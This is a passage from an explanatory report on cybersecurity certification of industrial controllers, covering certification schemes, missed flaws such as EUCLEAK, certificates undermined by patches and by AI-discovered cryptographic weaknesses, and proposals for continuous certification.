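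| Common Criteria | Product | Laboratory | Scored on five factors | Up to five years in the EU | Yes, up to the chosen score |
| EN 17640 | Product | Laboratory | Scored | Varies | Yes, for a fixed time |
| UN Regulation 155 | Organisation and vehicle type | National authority | List of threats | Three years for the organisation | Yes, strength unspecified |
| DO-326A and DO-356A | Process and aircraft | Aviation authority | Anyone who could interfere electronically | Life of the aircraft | Yes, refutation |
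| Cyber Resilience Act, ordinary product | Product and repair of flaws | Manufacturer | Chosen in its risk assessment | Usually at least five years | Regular tests, strength unspecified |
| AI Act, water supply | AI system | Usually its developer | Named types of attack | Life of the system | Strength unspecified |

The Common Criteria offer the clearest evidence about attackers, because the laboratory has to state how strong an attack the product resists. But they were designed for IT products such as smartcards, which don't control a physical process. None of the schemes limits recovery time or the lost area under the functionality curve, so a certified plant could take a month to recover without breaching its certificate.

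In June 2026, cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries urged company boards to look beyond this kind of compliance. "It is not enough to have controls," they wrote in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They said leaders must be confident that the controls will work in a real incident. A timed recovery drill would test whether they do more directly than most of the certificates in the table.

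### Do certified products have fewer flaws?

There is little evidence, and it consists mostly of flaws that certification missed. A striking case is EUCLEAK, an attack that Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published in 2024. It exploits a flaw in a cryptographic library for Infineon's security chips. Someone with physical access to a device, such as a YubiKey login token, could measure the chip's electromagnetic signals and recover its secret key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

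If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 1.7%. The evaluators more likely shared a blind spot, so many certificates for one component are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent examinations.

Certified industrial equipment can still have basic security faults. *OT:ICEFALL* (2022), a report by the security company Forescout, described 56 vulnerabilities in devices from ten makers, many of them basic design faults such as missing authentication. Of the affected product families, 74% had some form of security certification. Certification may still have reduced the number of faults, but judging that requires knowing what share of all product families on the market were certified. If that share was also 74%, the figure would suggest no effect, and if it was 95%, it would suggest that certified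 products were less often affected.

In *sec-certs*, a broader comparison, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) automatically matched Common Criteria certificates to public vulnerability records and found that some certification requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may not be the cause, because many of the products with the strictest certificates are smartcards, which run small programs and are hard for outsiders to study. Certificates for organisations look even less promising, since companies with clean compliance audits in the Honeywell survey had suffered significant incidents about as often as the other companies.

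A direct test would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could plant flaws in PLCs, send them to different laboratories without mentioning the flaws, and compare the share of planted flaws each laboratory finds. They could then repeat the test with another certification scheme to see which scheme is worth its price.

### How certificates go stale

Patches are the most common reason certificates fall out of date. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. If a maker releases a patch every month and each evaluation takes six months, the certified version is about six patches behind. A utility then has to choose between a certified PLC with known flaws and a patched one that nobody has evaluated. Similarly, if an outside body has approved a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, changes that may affect its conformity need additional approval.

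New attacks can undermine a certificate even if the product doesn't change, as in the example where the PLC's score fell from 21 to 9. A five-year certificate lasts about nine times as long as open-weight models have recently taken to match the best closed models in cybersecurity.

The third cause is a false assumption. A contractor may connect a modem to a PLC whose certificate assumes an isolated network. The assumption may also be mathematical. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and by mid-2027 they plan to move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards,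 which don't share the weaknesses.

Such a discovery could undermine a certificate. For example, the tank's PLC might install new firmware only if it carries the maker's digital signature, and a laboratory might have confirmed that the PLC rejects every file with a missing or invalid signature. The certificate relies on the assumption that only the maker can produce a valid signature. If an attacker could use a weakness in the mathematics to forge one, the PLC would accept the attacker's firmware, even though the signature check still worked as designed and every test result in the laboratory's report was still correct.

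The statement emphasises that the weaknesses have always existed, so any certificate that relied on the affected algorithms was wrong from the start. Certifiers can't yet tell which certificates to withdraw, because the algorithms are secret. There had been public signs that AI could find such weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. These attacks didn't affect systems in use.

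Replacing the cryptography can be harder in a plant than in an office. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum standards. It warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and in a device's built-in security hardware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports. Some owners will have to replace the hardware. The NSA also advised owners to inventory all the cryptography they use and to buy devices with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

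The ability to change algorithms matters because the replacements may have weaknesses too. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Experts judged that it fell far short of breaking either standard, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement. But the security of a PLC that can use only one algorithm depends on nobody finding a better attack during the device's service life, which may be 20 years.

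### Continuous certification

Continuous certification replaces occasional examinations with evidence that computers collect all the time. Whenever the PLC's maker changed the firmware, a computer would rerun the tests and recheck any proofs. The plant would report which firmware version each PLC runs and whether the certificate's assumptions still hold. If a check failed, the certifier could suspend the certificate the same day.

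Parts of this already exist. Car makers report on attacks every year under UN Regulation 155. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a body that has approved a product must follow new developments in security and audit how the maker handles vulnerabilities. The EU's version of the Common Criteria lets a laboratory evaluate the maker's procedure for issuing patches, so that some patches can be issued without waiting for a full evaluation. But all of these depend on people and on audits that may be months apart.

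Automation would help most with patches. A computer can recheck a proof after every change, and AI can now do much of the work of repairing proofs that fail. Automation would help less with new attacks, because repeating the same test every night doesn't cover attacks the test leaves out, and makers may gradually adapt their products to it. Certifiers would need to keep some tests secret and have skilled attackers with the latest AI models attack the product again at regular intervals. They could also rescore old attacks whenever a much stronger model appeared.

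Monitoring can detect a failed assumption only if someone has written it down. A network scan might reveal the contractor's modem. Once the names in the joint statement become public, a certifier with an inventory of algorithms could find the affected PLCs within hours. Without the inventory, engineers would have to examine the products one at a time.

Attackers can also falsify the evidence. Someone who has replaced a PLC's firmware can make it report the approved version number. A separate security chip could measure the firmware and sign the result, but an attacker who can forge signatures could forge that report too. An inspector could occasionally read the firmware directly from a few devices, a check that doesn't rely on the same cryptography.

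Suspending a certificate also doesn't make a plant safe. A town can't shut off its water the day its PLC loses certification, and a replacement may take months to arrive. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A continuous certificate for the tank's PLC could specify this fallback in advance. If the certificate were suspended, the utility would disconnect the modem, compare the PLC's program with a trusted copy and have someone read the gauge by eye.
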